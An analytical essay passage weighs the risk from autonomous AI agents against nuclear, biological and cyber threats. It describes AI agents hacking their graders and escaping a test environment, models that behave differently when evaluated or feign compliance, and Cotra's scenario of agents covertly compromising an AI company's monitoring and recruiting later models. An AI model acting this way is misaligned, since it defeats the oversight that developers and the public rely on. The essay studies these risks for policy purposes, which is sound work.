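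*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently and adds the precondition that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well in training and differently afterwards, and its developers would then overrate its safety. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list models' awareness of being evaluated among the tendencies that testers now have to deal with. Amodei gave another reason to doubt developers' judgement when he wrote that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

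The same review also distinguishes having the wrong goals from seeking power. A misaligned system might just do its job badly, but it might also seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith expects power-seeking to include acquiring resources, improving the system's own thinking, developing technology, staying in existence and stopping people from changing the system's goals. The fourth step requires this behaviour to do great damage, for which he suggests a threshold of $1 trillion.

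The argument seems weakest at step 5. After a trillion dollars of damage, governments and companies would have strong reasons to act, and humans would permanently lose control only if those efforts failed every time. Someone who accepts the first four steps could still expect a disaster followed by a recovery, which is roughly what Hinton expects from an AI Chernobyl.

For correction to fail completely, agents would probably have to weaken it before people noticed. AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra described how this might happen in a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. Agents would set up a covert, lasting operation inside an AI company. They would recruit newer and more capable models, try to align them with the group's interests, and compromise the company's security and monitoring. Later models would then strengthen the operation instead of replacing the faulty ones. Cotra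 considers it plausible that this could end in a takeover, and she thought leading agents could probably set up such an operation within six months. Her scenario still requires several generations of models to cooperate while staff miss or misread the signs.

Carlsmith also wrote the argument in reverse, listing ways in which the catastrophe might not happen. The shortest version has three:

- People can't build the systems, or can't afford to.
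- Safe systems turn out not to be much harder to build than dangerous ones.
- Dangerous systems never take enough power to cause an existential catastrophe.

Any one of these outcomes would be enough. Reversing the argument is a useful check, because the same reasoning can make an outcome look less likely when it is presented as a long chain of conditions. It also shows where policy could help. Amodei mostly proposes to secure the second and third outcomes through more careful training, better inspection of models and a willingness to hold a model back.

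### How agents differ from weapons

Carlsmith explains how agents might become dangerous, but ranking them with nuclear and biological weapons also requires explaining how the dangers differ. People who rank agents highly point to their ability to adapt to countermeasures, copy themselves, act faster than institutions respond, and continue without a natural end point.

Adaptation is probably the most important of these. A power-seeking agent might plan a way around the people trying to contain it. It could hide its activity, move to another computer or persuade someone to leave it running. Radioactive contamination can be deadly, but it doesn't adapt to the cleanup. Because an agent could learn from a defence and later get past it, the defence's past success is weaker evidence of safety than it would be with a passive hazard.

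Copying makes an agent hard to remove. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has discussed research on an AI "worm", a program that breaks into computers and installs itself on them. Single break-in attempts often failed, but the worm kept copying itself and the copies attacked across the network at once, which made the operation as a whole resilient. Clark expects that some agents could end up running on other people's computers beyond human control, and that people may need defensive agents to hunt them.

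People also spread copies of models. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone can download and alter them, and nobody can recall every copy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that such open models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. A dangerous capability that one company guards might therefore be freely available within a year.

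Speed matters because an agent can take many actions in the time a committee needs to meet, and because the technology can change between one law and the next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI models, which in four years went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. One of his later proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a company uses a much more capable model to help build its successor. That would give evaluators more time, though most legislatures would need far longer.

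The fourth feature is that the harm may not end on its own. A nuclear explosion is over quickly, although fire, fallout and retaliation may follow. An epidemic slows as people gain immunity or avoid one another. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as maximising a company's income, has no point at which it would be finished. If it had also secured its own computers and money, the harm could continue until someone stopped it.

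These features separate agents from bombs more clearly than from pathogens. A virus also copies itself, spreads faster than governments act, and can mutate so that a vaccine no longer works well. But mutation is random, while an agent could foresee a countermeasure and prepare for it. On the other hand, a virus needs only living hosts, while an agent needs electricity, suitable computers and usually a network connection. People can cut all of these off if they can find the copies and accept the disruption of shutting down the machines.

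### The inclusion argument

A separate argument for a high ranking is that an agent beyond human control could carry out a cyberattack or arrange the release of a pathogen. If it can do everything that human attackers can do with those means, its worst case is at least as bad as theirs.

If an uncontrolled agent could cause every disaster that people could cause with biological weapons, then the worst disaster it could cause would be at least as severe as the worst biological one. It may be more severe, because an agent could also combine attacks, such as by releasing a pathogen during an attack on hospital computers. It could even cause a permanent loss of human control, which no pathogen could bring about by itself.

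The argument depends on whether *A* includes *B*, which varies with the weapon. This condition is easiest to meet for cyberattacks, because agents normally act through software. It is harder to meet for biological weapons, because producing a pathogen takes laboratory work. An agent would have to hire, deceive or coerce people with the right skills, or gain control of automated equipment. The condition is hardest to meet for nuclear weapons, since safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing their use, according to RAND. For now, the argument supports ranking an uncontrolled agent's worst case at least as high as a cyberattack's. It supports the comparison with biological and nuclear weapons only if one assumes that agents will later gain the necessary access.

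Even where the condition holds, the argument orders worst cases and has no bearing on how likely they are. Here is an invented example, with all the chances covering the same period:

| Invented event | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| People release an engineered pathogen | 2% | 10 million | 200,000 |
| An uncontrolled agent releases the same pathogen | 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 |
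| An uncontrolled agent causes a worse disaster | 0.01% | 100 million | 10,000 |

The agent's worst case is ten times as deadly as anything the people do, but its expected toll is 20,000 deaths, a tenth of theirs. With different numbers, the agent's expected toll could be the higher one. The inclusion argument holds in both cases, so a government can't use it to decide where to spend additional money.

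The argument that AI agents rank with the worst threats because they could use any of those weapons also applies to states. A large state can use cyberattacks, pathogens and, in some cases, nuclear warheads, so its worst case is at least as bad as that of each weapon. Yet few people would list "states" as a threat between pandemics and cyberattacks. They would want to know which states might act, why, and what restrains them, and the same questions apply to agents.

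### Evidence that the capabilities are growing

Some of the abilities in Carlsmith's first step can be measured, and they have improved quickly. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

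METR's January figures implied that the length of the tasks agents can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the doubling time closer to four months. At either rate, the length grows several-fold in a year. This matters because an agent that loses track of its plan after ten minutes can't run a covert operation, whatever its goals.

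But METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can't show whether the latest models have kept to the trend. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The times are how long the tasks take human workers, not how long a model can run unattended. A 50% success rate is poor for an agent that would have to avoid detection at every stage, and METR's tasks don't include defenders trying to find and remove the agent.

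The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI models on the skills they would need to replicate themselves, which is closer to loss of control. These skills include obtaining money and computing power and copying a model onto a new machine. The success rate of the best models rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The Institute ran the tests in controlled settings and cautioned that success there does not show that a model could replicate itself in real conditions.

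The 60% figure can make the risk look higher or lower than it is. If replication takes four separate skills and an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing all four in one attempt is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. But an agent that could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The worm in Clark's example gained the same advantage from numbers. This calculation assumes that failed attempts alert nobody, but in practice a failed break-in often leads people to block the next one. How well defenders learn from failed attempts may therefore matter as much as the agent's success rate.

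Amodei claims that AI has sped up its own development since the summer of 2026. If he is right, any of these figures will go out of date sooner. Outsiders have trouble checking the claim, partly because the best-known independent measure has reached the limit of what it can measure.

### Capability, inclination and opportunity

The strongest objection to this case is that an ability does no harm unless it is used, and an agent that can copy itself might never try to or might never get the chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* similarly argues that more advanced AI can also come with stronger safeguards and better detection of malicious activity. If so, risk could fall even as scores on METR's tasks or the replication tests rise.

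The objection applies to Amodei's reasoning about the Hugging Face agents. He imagines a future swarm with greater capabilities "but a similar level of *misalignment*". Capabilities have risen steadily for years, so it is reasonable to expect them to keep growing. The assumption that misalignment will stay at a similar level is less secure, since developers responded to the incident by working on alignment and might succeed.

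Those who rank agents highly reply that inclination may be growing as well. Cotra says that from one generation to the next, agents could act on a larger scale, cooperate more with one another, pursue more ambitious and longer-term misaligned goals, and deceive more. She thinks another jump like the recent one could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden operation going. Evan Hubinger, an AI scientist quoted by Tom's Hardware, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

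Hinton's point about subgoals is a different kind of reply. If seeking power is useful for most goals, an agent doesn't need a separate inclination towards it. More capable agents would be better at noticing when power is useful, so capability could itself produce some of the inclination. The Hugging Face incident partly fits this account, since the agents tried to hack the system that graded their work. But a better grade is a narrow aim that ends with the test. The incident is good evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that they will pursue lasting power over people, which Carlsmith's fifth step requires.

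People deliberately give agents much of their opportunity to cause harm. Customers connect agents to company email, code and payment systems because an agent without that access isn't much use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that agents' autonomy and the number of releases have both been rising, although worries about reliability and security still hold back adoption. Access to biological laboratories and nuclear command systems is far more restricted, and giving agents more freedom in offices doesn't give them more opportunity to use either.

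The disagreement about inclination should be easier to settle than the one about extinction. Developers can test whether each new model is more or less likely than the last to deceive its overseers or evade their controls. If those tendencies fell while capability rose, Amodei's assumption would look too pessimistic. But a fall would be hard to interpret in models that can tell when they are being tested.

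## The case for ranking them lower

People who rank autonomous agents below nuclear, biological and cyber threats mostly accept that agents sometimes break rules, but they doubt that this will lead to mass harm. They give three reasons. Humans can intervene at every stage of an agent's development and use, and can give it more freedom only after it has behaved well with less. Finally, an agent needs physical means to kill large numbers of people, and usually a person who intends the harm.

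Someone can hold any of these views without the others. For example, a person may think busy staff approve whatever an agent puts in front of them but doubt that it could make a pathogen. Another may expect automated laboratories to make that possible but still trust an agent that has worked well for years.

### Oversight at every phase

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to order its medical supplies. People can step in at six phases:

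| Phase | Who can step in | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | A bad tendency, such as hiding failed tasks, before the model has access to anything |
| Testing | The developer and outside evaluators | The release of a model that still has the tendency, or that has a dangerous skill |
| Release | The developer and the hospital | Access the agent doesn't need, such as patient records or an unlimited budget |
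| Approval of plans | The hospital's buyer | A bad method, such as cancelling another ward's orders to save money |
| Approval of actions | The buyer | A single harmful step, such as a payment to an unknown supplier |
| Review and rollback | The buyer and auditors | Further harm, by switching the agent off, cancelling its orders and restoring old records |

In the early phases, the developer can help every customer by training away a model's tendency to hide failures. But the developer knows nothing about this particular hospital. The buyer knows that intensive care can't wait a week for tubing, but can't see how the developer trained the model. Because people at different phases have different information, they should notice different mistakes.

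Approving a plan also catches different problems from approving an action. The Australian who wanted a place in a gym class would probably have objected to a plan that included cancelling someone else's reservation. But a plan to "contact suppliers" sounds harmless, and a reviewer would have to read the message itself to see that the agent was about to send the suppliers patients' names.

Review comes too late to prevent harm, but it can limit it. It works well for a mistaken order and badly for leaked records, because a leak can't be undone. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all* points out that agents are attractive because nobody has to supervise every step. The hospital could therefore let its agent reorder gloves freely and require a person's signature only for new suppliers, large payments and anything else it couldn't undo.

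Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect this kind of work to spread. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a future in which people and organisations keep most of the control, and controlling AI takes up a growing share of people's jobs. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that doing so doesn't require drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

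As a last resort, developers can also shut off today's AI systems if they go rogue, although some experts worry that future systems will resist (Broad and Metz, 2026, *AI could possibly end humanity*). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at five things before people could lose control of it: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Hiding actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown are all ways to defeat human checks. The oversight argument is therefore strongest for current agents, and tests of those three abilities should give early warning if the argument is weakening.

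In the Hugging Face break-in, agents got out of a test environment that people had built to contain them, which looks like a counterexample. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the way people managed the agents. Recorded Future is a security company, so it has an interest in that diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, the incident is evidence that people applied the checks badly, which better management could fix. The incident would be much more worrying if the agents had beaten checks that people had applied well.

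### Why several weak checks can beat one strong one

None of these checks has to be very good. Suppose that each of the five phases before the harm (training, testing, release, approval of plans and approval of actions) stops 70% of dangerous behaviour and misses 30%. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all five is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24%

A single check that stops 99% would miss 1%, about four times as much. Even four of the weak checks would together miss 0.81%, slightly less than the single check. Review and rollback would then limit the damage from whatever got through.

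This means developers may not need a perfect test for misalignment, which some people doubt they will ever build. People run other dangerous technologies the same way. An airline also has mechanics, checklists and air traffic controllers, so it doesn't rely on its pilots being perfect.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a miss at one doesn't make a miss at another more likely. This assumption could fail with agents. A model that can tell when people are watching might behave well in testing and also write innocent-looking plans. A company might use copies of the same model to check both plans and actions, so that both checks have the same blind spot. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a Georgetown University workshop report, also warns that agents may collude with one another.

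People can also cause the checks to fail together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats competition between developers as its own source of catastrophic risk, because it could push them to release AI unsafely. A company in a hurry might cut its testing short, release the model with too much access and tell staff to approve plans faster, all at the same time.

A small chance of joint failure matters a great deal. Suppose that in 5% of cases some common cause defeats all five checks at once, and that they are independent in the other 95%. The share of dangerous behaviour that gets through is then:

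0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0024) ≈ 0.052, or about 5.2%

That is more than 20 times the earlier figure. Adding a sixth and seventh check of the same kind would hardly help, because the total can't fall below the 5% that defeats every check. The company would do better to vary its checks, for example by using a different developer's model to review plans, or by giving the final say on release to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on it.

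### Trust in stages

Oversight limits what an agent can do without anyone noticing. Gradual trust-building limits what it can do at all until people know it better.

Suppose an online shop gets a new coding agent. At first the agent can only read the shop's code, so a mistake means a programmer gets a wrong answer. The shop then lets it propose changes, which a programmer accepts or rejects. A bad proposal wastes a few minutes, unless the programmer misses the fault. If few proposals need correcting, the agent may start making changes itself, but only ones the shop can quickly reverse. It is allowed to rearrange a page, for example, but not to delete customer data, so a mistake might spoil the page for ten minutes. The agent works on the live system alone only after months of this, and people review the results afterwards.

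The claim is that each stage limits the harm from a mistake while people learn how the agent behaves. Suppose a hidden flaw gives the agent a 1 in 200 chance, on each task, of doing far more than anyone asked. The chance that the flaw appears at least once in 500 proposals is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. The company will therefore probably discover the flaw when the only consequence is a rejected proposal. If the agent had worked alone from the start, the company might have discovered the flaw when the agent wiped a database, as in Apollo Research's example of a deviation. Once the company finds the flaw, it can have it repaired or keep the agent at the proposal stage permanently.

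Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against scenarios in which an AI system misunderstands a goal and causes a disaster. They argue that a system would have to work reliably in less critical settings before people let it make consequential decisions, and that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail in those settings. OpenAI applies a similar idea to whole models by conducting separate safety reviews before internal use and before public release.

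All of this assumes that an agent will behave at a higher stage much as it does at a lower one. This is true of random flaws but not of flaws that appear only when the agent has more freedom.

#### Published levels of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales for autonomy, which measure different things. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* uses a three-level scale taken from a 1990 design for intelligent control systems. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set, one at level 2 can also adapt to changes around it, and one at level 3 can develop its own objectives. The top level of the six-level scale for self-driving cars is a car that needs no supervision from a driver. The paper uses the three-level scale instead because the one for cars has no level for a system that develops its own objectives.

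The shop's coding agent could stay at level 2 of the three-level scale the whole time it is in use, because people always set its tasks. The company's stages differ from the scale in that they describe the agent's permissions rather than its abilities. A company can revoke a permission in minutes, but removing an ability would be much harder. Gradual trust-building mostly relies on permissions, so it works only as long as the agent can't get around them.

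Toner and colleagues avoid levels and treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases with four features:

- the complexity of the system's goals
- the complexity of the environment it works in
- how far it makes and adapts its own plans
- how directly it acts, as opposed to advising a person

A chatbot that suggests hacking techniques is low on direct action, because nothing happens unless its user follows the advice. A system that carries out a whole break-in after one general instruction is high on all four. A system that can win a staged hacking contest by itself, where the setting is simpler and less is at stake, falls between them.

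These features help in designing stages because people can increase them one at a time. Letting the shop's agent make changes instead of only proposing them mainly increases direct action. Asking it to redesign the whole website would make its goal more complex, and the company might sensibly go back to having it only propose changes for that job, even if it already fixes small bugs alone.

Longer tasks also need a separate stage of testing. Toner and colleagues point out that an agent that can fail at each step is less likely to finish a task with more steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 10 steps without an error, but only a 13% chance of completing 100. In May 2024, the workshop's participants asked an agent to reserve a library book, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have improved a lot since then, but a good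 record on short tasks is still weak evidence that they can complete long ones.

The same is true of an agent that starts to work with other agents. Nick Jennings, an AI researcher, argues in Loughborough University's *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it's artificial societies* (2026) that agents which cooperate, compete and resolve conflicts form a society. A company that has tested each agent separately hasn't tested how they behave together.

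#### Will people climb slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time for this kind of learning. In a talk about the essay, Narayanan distinguished four stages: the invention of a capability (such as a language model), the development of products that use it (such as an AI code editor), their early adoption, and the wider adaptation that follows. Moving from one stage to the next takes time, and people can find faults along the way.

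The essay's critics doubt that the past is a good guide. In the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems logically right, because a slow start can be followed by a sudden change. But this doesn't show that the change will be sudden, and a company can introduce an agent in stages whichever side is correct.

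A more practical worry is that people will skip stages. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Dom Selvon, a technology executive, warns that companies give software agents real credentials and authority and then let them read emails and websites where any outsider could plant instructions. A company that gives an agent this much access and authority has put it near the top stage on the first day.

Staged trust also does little against someone who wants to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), writing that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. The argument therefore supports a lower ranking for the risk from agents that legitimate users run, but not for the risk of misuse.

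### Agents that nobody should build

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* argues that AI should never have complete freedom, however well it has behaved, whereas supporters of gradual trust-building think an agent can earn more freedom. The paper opposes only level 3 systems that work without responsible human oversight.

One reason is that a system able to change its objectives could replace the one people gave it with one that harms them. Another is that AI systems learn from human data and may pick up human faults, including deception. The paper cites experiments in which models appeared to comply while pursuing different goals, and warns that people may discover such behaviour only after release. If so, a deceptive system might also have a long record of good behaviour. The paper also rejects a time limit on the restriction, because some of its arguments will always apply.

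Yoshua Bengio has taken a related approach, according to Fortune, by starting a nonprofit called LawZero, with $30 million in funding, to build "non-agentic" AI that would help keep other companies' systems safe. An AI that only assesses proposed actions could be one of the checks on an agent without being another agent that people have to check.

In practice, the two positions agree about most agents. Both would accept the shop's coding agent, even at its last stage, because people still set its tasks and review its work. They disagree about an agent that chooses its own objectives and has nobody responsible for it. A supporter of gradual trust could approve it after a long enough track record, while *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* would still reject it.

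They also differ in how many developers have to cooperate. One company can introduce its agents in stages whatever its rivals do, but a ban on fully autonomous agents protects people only if nearly every capable developer obeys it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to strict controls on who can have powerful AI, argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that rivals can match the leading models within months. A ban might still be worth having if it delayed such agents or made companies liable for them, but it couldn't be the only protection.

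### Harm needs means, and usually a person

Even an agent that escaped all oversight would still be a program on a computer. Mark Molyneux of the data protection company Commvault told ITPro that "there are real-world barriers between generating an instruction and carrying it out", citing nuclear weapons and guns as examples. Scientific American reported that RAND researchers concluded AI would need several capabilities at once to cause extinction, including control over the physical systems involved.

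CNA's *How would AI kill all humans*, a professor's commentary from September 2026, argues that a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom confuses intelligence with power. In the thought experiment, people tell a superintelligent AI system to make paper clips, and it turns everything on Earth into paper clips, including the people. According to the commentary, the system would need planning permission for its factories, neighbours would take it to court and activists would block the bulldozers. Data centres already face some of these obstacles.

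The point applies well to anything people can see being built. It is weaker for harm an agent could prepare in secret, so Cotra's scenario of a covert operation inside an AI company is harder to dismiss than the one involving factories.

Biological weapons are a better test, since people could make them in secret. Like RAND, Narayanan and Kapoor think an attacker who has the necessary information still faces several practical steps, such as obtaining the materials. They propose making these later steps harder by screening synthetic biology orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would work whether the attacker was a person, a person using an AI system or an AI agent.

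However, the physical barriers are lower than they sound, because people sell laboratory work as a service. The same CNA commentary describes researchers at Stanford University who used an AI model to design 16 new viruses. They sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which posted the viruses back in test tubes. The experiment cost at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars. These scientists had a legitimate purpose, but an agent with money could also place an order. Toner and colleagues note that an agent confined to the internet could hire people or have goods delivered. The success of such an order would depend partly on how carefully the laboratory checks its customers.

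The argument barely applies to cyberattacks, because an agent that can run software already has most of what it needs to carry one out. The argument is therefore strong for ranking agents below biological and nuclear weapons but weak for ranking them below cyber threats.

#### People as the main danger

A related view is that the intent to do harm comes from people. A RAND report described how attackers might create a new pathogen in a laboratory and spread it in several places at once. Even in this doomsday scenario, according to the Los Angeles Times, RAND expected people to oversee and carry out the attack. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such research can also lead to vaccines, so the person's purpose mattered more than any inclination the AI system might have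 had.

Oren Etzioni, the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that if he had to worry about either an AI system or a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions, "it is no contest. The worry is the virus." A virus can kill people without a goal or a plan, and viruses have already killed millions.

Security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade called the doomsday arguments science fiction in an Associated Press article that the Los Angeles Times republished. He said AI companies find these arguments tempting because they help to recruit a certain kind of employee. That motive is a reason to discount what the companies claim about their own products, but it doesn't show that the claims are false, and it doesn't apply to academics who have nothing to sell.

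Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also worries more about people than about a runaway agent. According to the broadcaster TVW, he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and thinks "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will decide what information people see. He is worried about the owners of AI systems, who needn't be criminals or terrorists. LeCun and Etzioni both rank a runaway agent low, but they aren't ranking by the same measure, because the harm LeCun fears can't be counted in deaths.

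The journalist Carl Franzen agrees that people who use AI against other people are the greater danger. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) also writes that he believes any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This is a weaker reason for optimism, since the system in Bostrom's paper clip story is brilliant at its task and indifferent to people. Franzen also suggests that people could fight back with comparably powerful AI systems on their side, a defense that doesn't depend on a hostile system having good values.

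### Multiplying the assumptions

A long-time builder of autonomous systems used a more general argument in an October 2026 essay on three types of AI risk. It is that a catastrophe caused by agents requires a chain of assumptions, all of which have to be true. Suppose there are five:

1. Developers build agents capable enough to threaten humanity.
2. Some of those agents pursue goals that conflict with people's.
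3. They escape oversight.
4. They get the means to cause mass harm.
5. People fail to stop them in time.

If each of the five steps has a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The whole story can still feel about 50% likely when each step does, and adding detail makes it more vivid but less probable.

The result is very sensitive to the chance assigned to each step, though. If each step has a 90% chance, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is 19 times the result when each step has a 50% chance. People who disagree about whether a step's chance is closer to 50% or 90% will therefore reach very different results. They can't settle who is right by multiplying the chances, but they do have to say which step they doubt.

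A deeper problem is that the steps probably aren't independent. Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is the chance of that step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. An agent capable enough to threaten humanity is presumably also better at escaping oversight, getting hold of weapons and resisting attempts to stop it, so the first step makes the others more likely.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that agents turn out to be far more capable than the people overseeing them. If they do, each of the five steps has a 90% chance. If they don't, each has a 10% chance. Someone who looks at any one step separately will correctly put it at 50%, because that is halfway between 90% and 10%. But the chance of all five is:

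(0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.295, or about 30%

This is nearly ten times the 3% that comes from multiplying the five 50% figures, although each step has the same chance in both calculations.

Dependence between the steps can also make the last one less likely than it looks in isolation. If agents caused great damage at one step, people would be alarmed and might try much harder to prevent the next. Carlsmith's version of the chain allows for both effects, because each of his steps assumes that the earlier ones have happened. But anyone estimating the probabilities still has to imagine a world in which things have already gone badly, and judge how likely the next step would be there.

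The oversight argument has the same weakness as the chain argument. It multiplies the chances that separate checks fail, while the chain argument multiplies the chances that separate steps happen, and both reach a small number by assuming that these events are independent. If agents became much more capable than their overseers, that assumption would fail in both calculations. Together, the two arguments are therefore less reassuring than two unrelated arguments would be.

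Finally, 3% may not be low enough to justify a low ranking. Fortune reported that Bengio said even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. With about 8 billion people alive, a 3% chance of killing everyone amounts to 240 million expected deaths. The chain argument would put agents below pandemics in expected harm only if it showed that the chance of catastrophe is much lower than 3%, or that the likely catastrophe is much smaller than extinction.

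## How much harm each threat could do

A 3% chance of catastrophe means little without an estimate of how large the catastrophe would be. People can base estimates for nuclear weapons and disease on known death tolls, but for autonomous agents they have a short list of incidents and a lot of informed guesswork.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes harm by its size, its timing (sudden and brief, or delayed and lasting) and how deeply it damages political, economic and social systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for that work. The table below describes similar aspects of harm in more concrete terms. An entry is marked "observed" if the harm has happened, "modelled" if researchers calculated it from stated assumptions, and "conjectured" if it depends on argument or opinion.

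| | Nuclear | Biological | Cyber | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst event on record | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945: about 110,000 to 210,000 deaths (observed) | Black Death, 14th century: tens of millions of deaths (observed) | NotPetya, 2017: more than $10 billion (observed) | Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026: no reported deaths (observed) |
| Credible worst case | Famine after a US–Russian war: more than 5 billion deaths (modelled) | Engineered pathogens that kill almost everyone they infect (conjectured) | Long failures of power, water and hospitals (conjectured) | A botnet that costs hundreds of billions of dollars; later, permanent loss of control (conjectured) |
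| Speed | Blasts within hours, famine over years (modelled) | Months to years (observed) | Hours to days (observed) | Days for a break-in (observed); years for a gradual loss of control (conjectured) |
| Who can cause it | Nine states (observed) | Nature (observed); states and skilled groups (conjectured) | States and criminals (observed) | Anyone who runs a capable agent with too much access (observed for small harms, conjectured for large ones) |
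| What stops it | Deterrence and command safeguards (observed) | Isolation, immunity and vaccines (observed) | Patches, backups and disconnection (observed) | Shutdown by the developer (observed); no proven method once copies have spread worldwide (conjectured) |
| Recovery | Both cities rebuilt (observed); slow and partial after a large war (conjectured) | Yes, after every past pandemic (observed) | Yes, usually within weeks or months (observed) | Yes so far (observed); none after permanent loss of control (conjectured) |

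### Deaths on record and deaths in models

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many people were in the two cities at the time. Nine countries together now hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia modelled the famine that could follow a nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, causing harvests to fail. The team estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. These estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and researchers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to stay aloft, but a critic can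 rerun the model with less soot and get a smaller death toll. Scenarios for autonomous agents are rarely detailed enough to recalculate in this way, and most of those that Apollo Research collected were too vague for anyone to estimate the harm.

Disease has killed far more people than nuclear weapons have. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including people who died because hospitals were full. No known deliberate release of a pathogen has killed on a similar scale, so every worst-case estimate for a biological weapon is extrapolated from natural disease to a pathogen people might design.

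### Cyberattacks, and the gap between money and deaths

Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with the NotPetya malware in June 2017. The malware spread around the world within hours and wiped computers at shipping firms, drug makers and hospitals. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

Nobody has linked a large number of deaths to NotPetya. Deaths from cyberattacks usually result from delays, which makes them hard to trace to the attack. King's College Hospital in London said in 2025 that a patient had died during a cyberattack on its blood-testing supplier, and that a long wait for a test result had contributed to the death.

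Comparing this kind of harm with a pandemic requires deciding how much financial loss is as bad as one death. Thresholds for catastrophe imply an answer, though probably unintentionally. According to Rai, the survey of 272 experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which equates one death with $100,000. OpenAI's Governance Framework sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per death. Its Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, which implies roughly $100 million per death or grave injury.

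If financial damage is converted into deaths at the experts' rate, NotPetya was as bad as 100,000 deaths, close to the low estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At the rate in the Preparedness Framework, it was as bad as about 100. The people who wrote these thresholds joined the death toll and the dollar figure with "or" and may never have meant them as equivalents. Still, ranking agents against pathogens requires some rate of this kind, because the harm people expect from agents in the near term is mostly financial.

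### What agents have done, and the botnet conjecture

Agents have done little damage so far by any of these measures. The incidents of 2026 include break-ins at several companies and a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to police. Nobody has reported a death from them, or losses close to NotPetya's. In all the autonomous cyberattacks that ABC News covers, developers had removed safeguards to test the limits of their models. The attacks are therefore a poor guide to what agents do in ordinary use, though some people will run agents without safeguards in future.

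Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the AI hacks were "early warning shots". He thinks they have been minor because the "systems aren't that powerful yet", but could become major within the next couple of years unless companies and governments secure their systems better (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'*).

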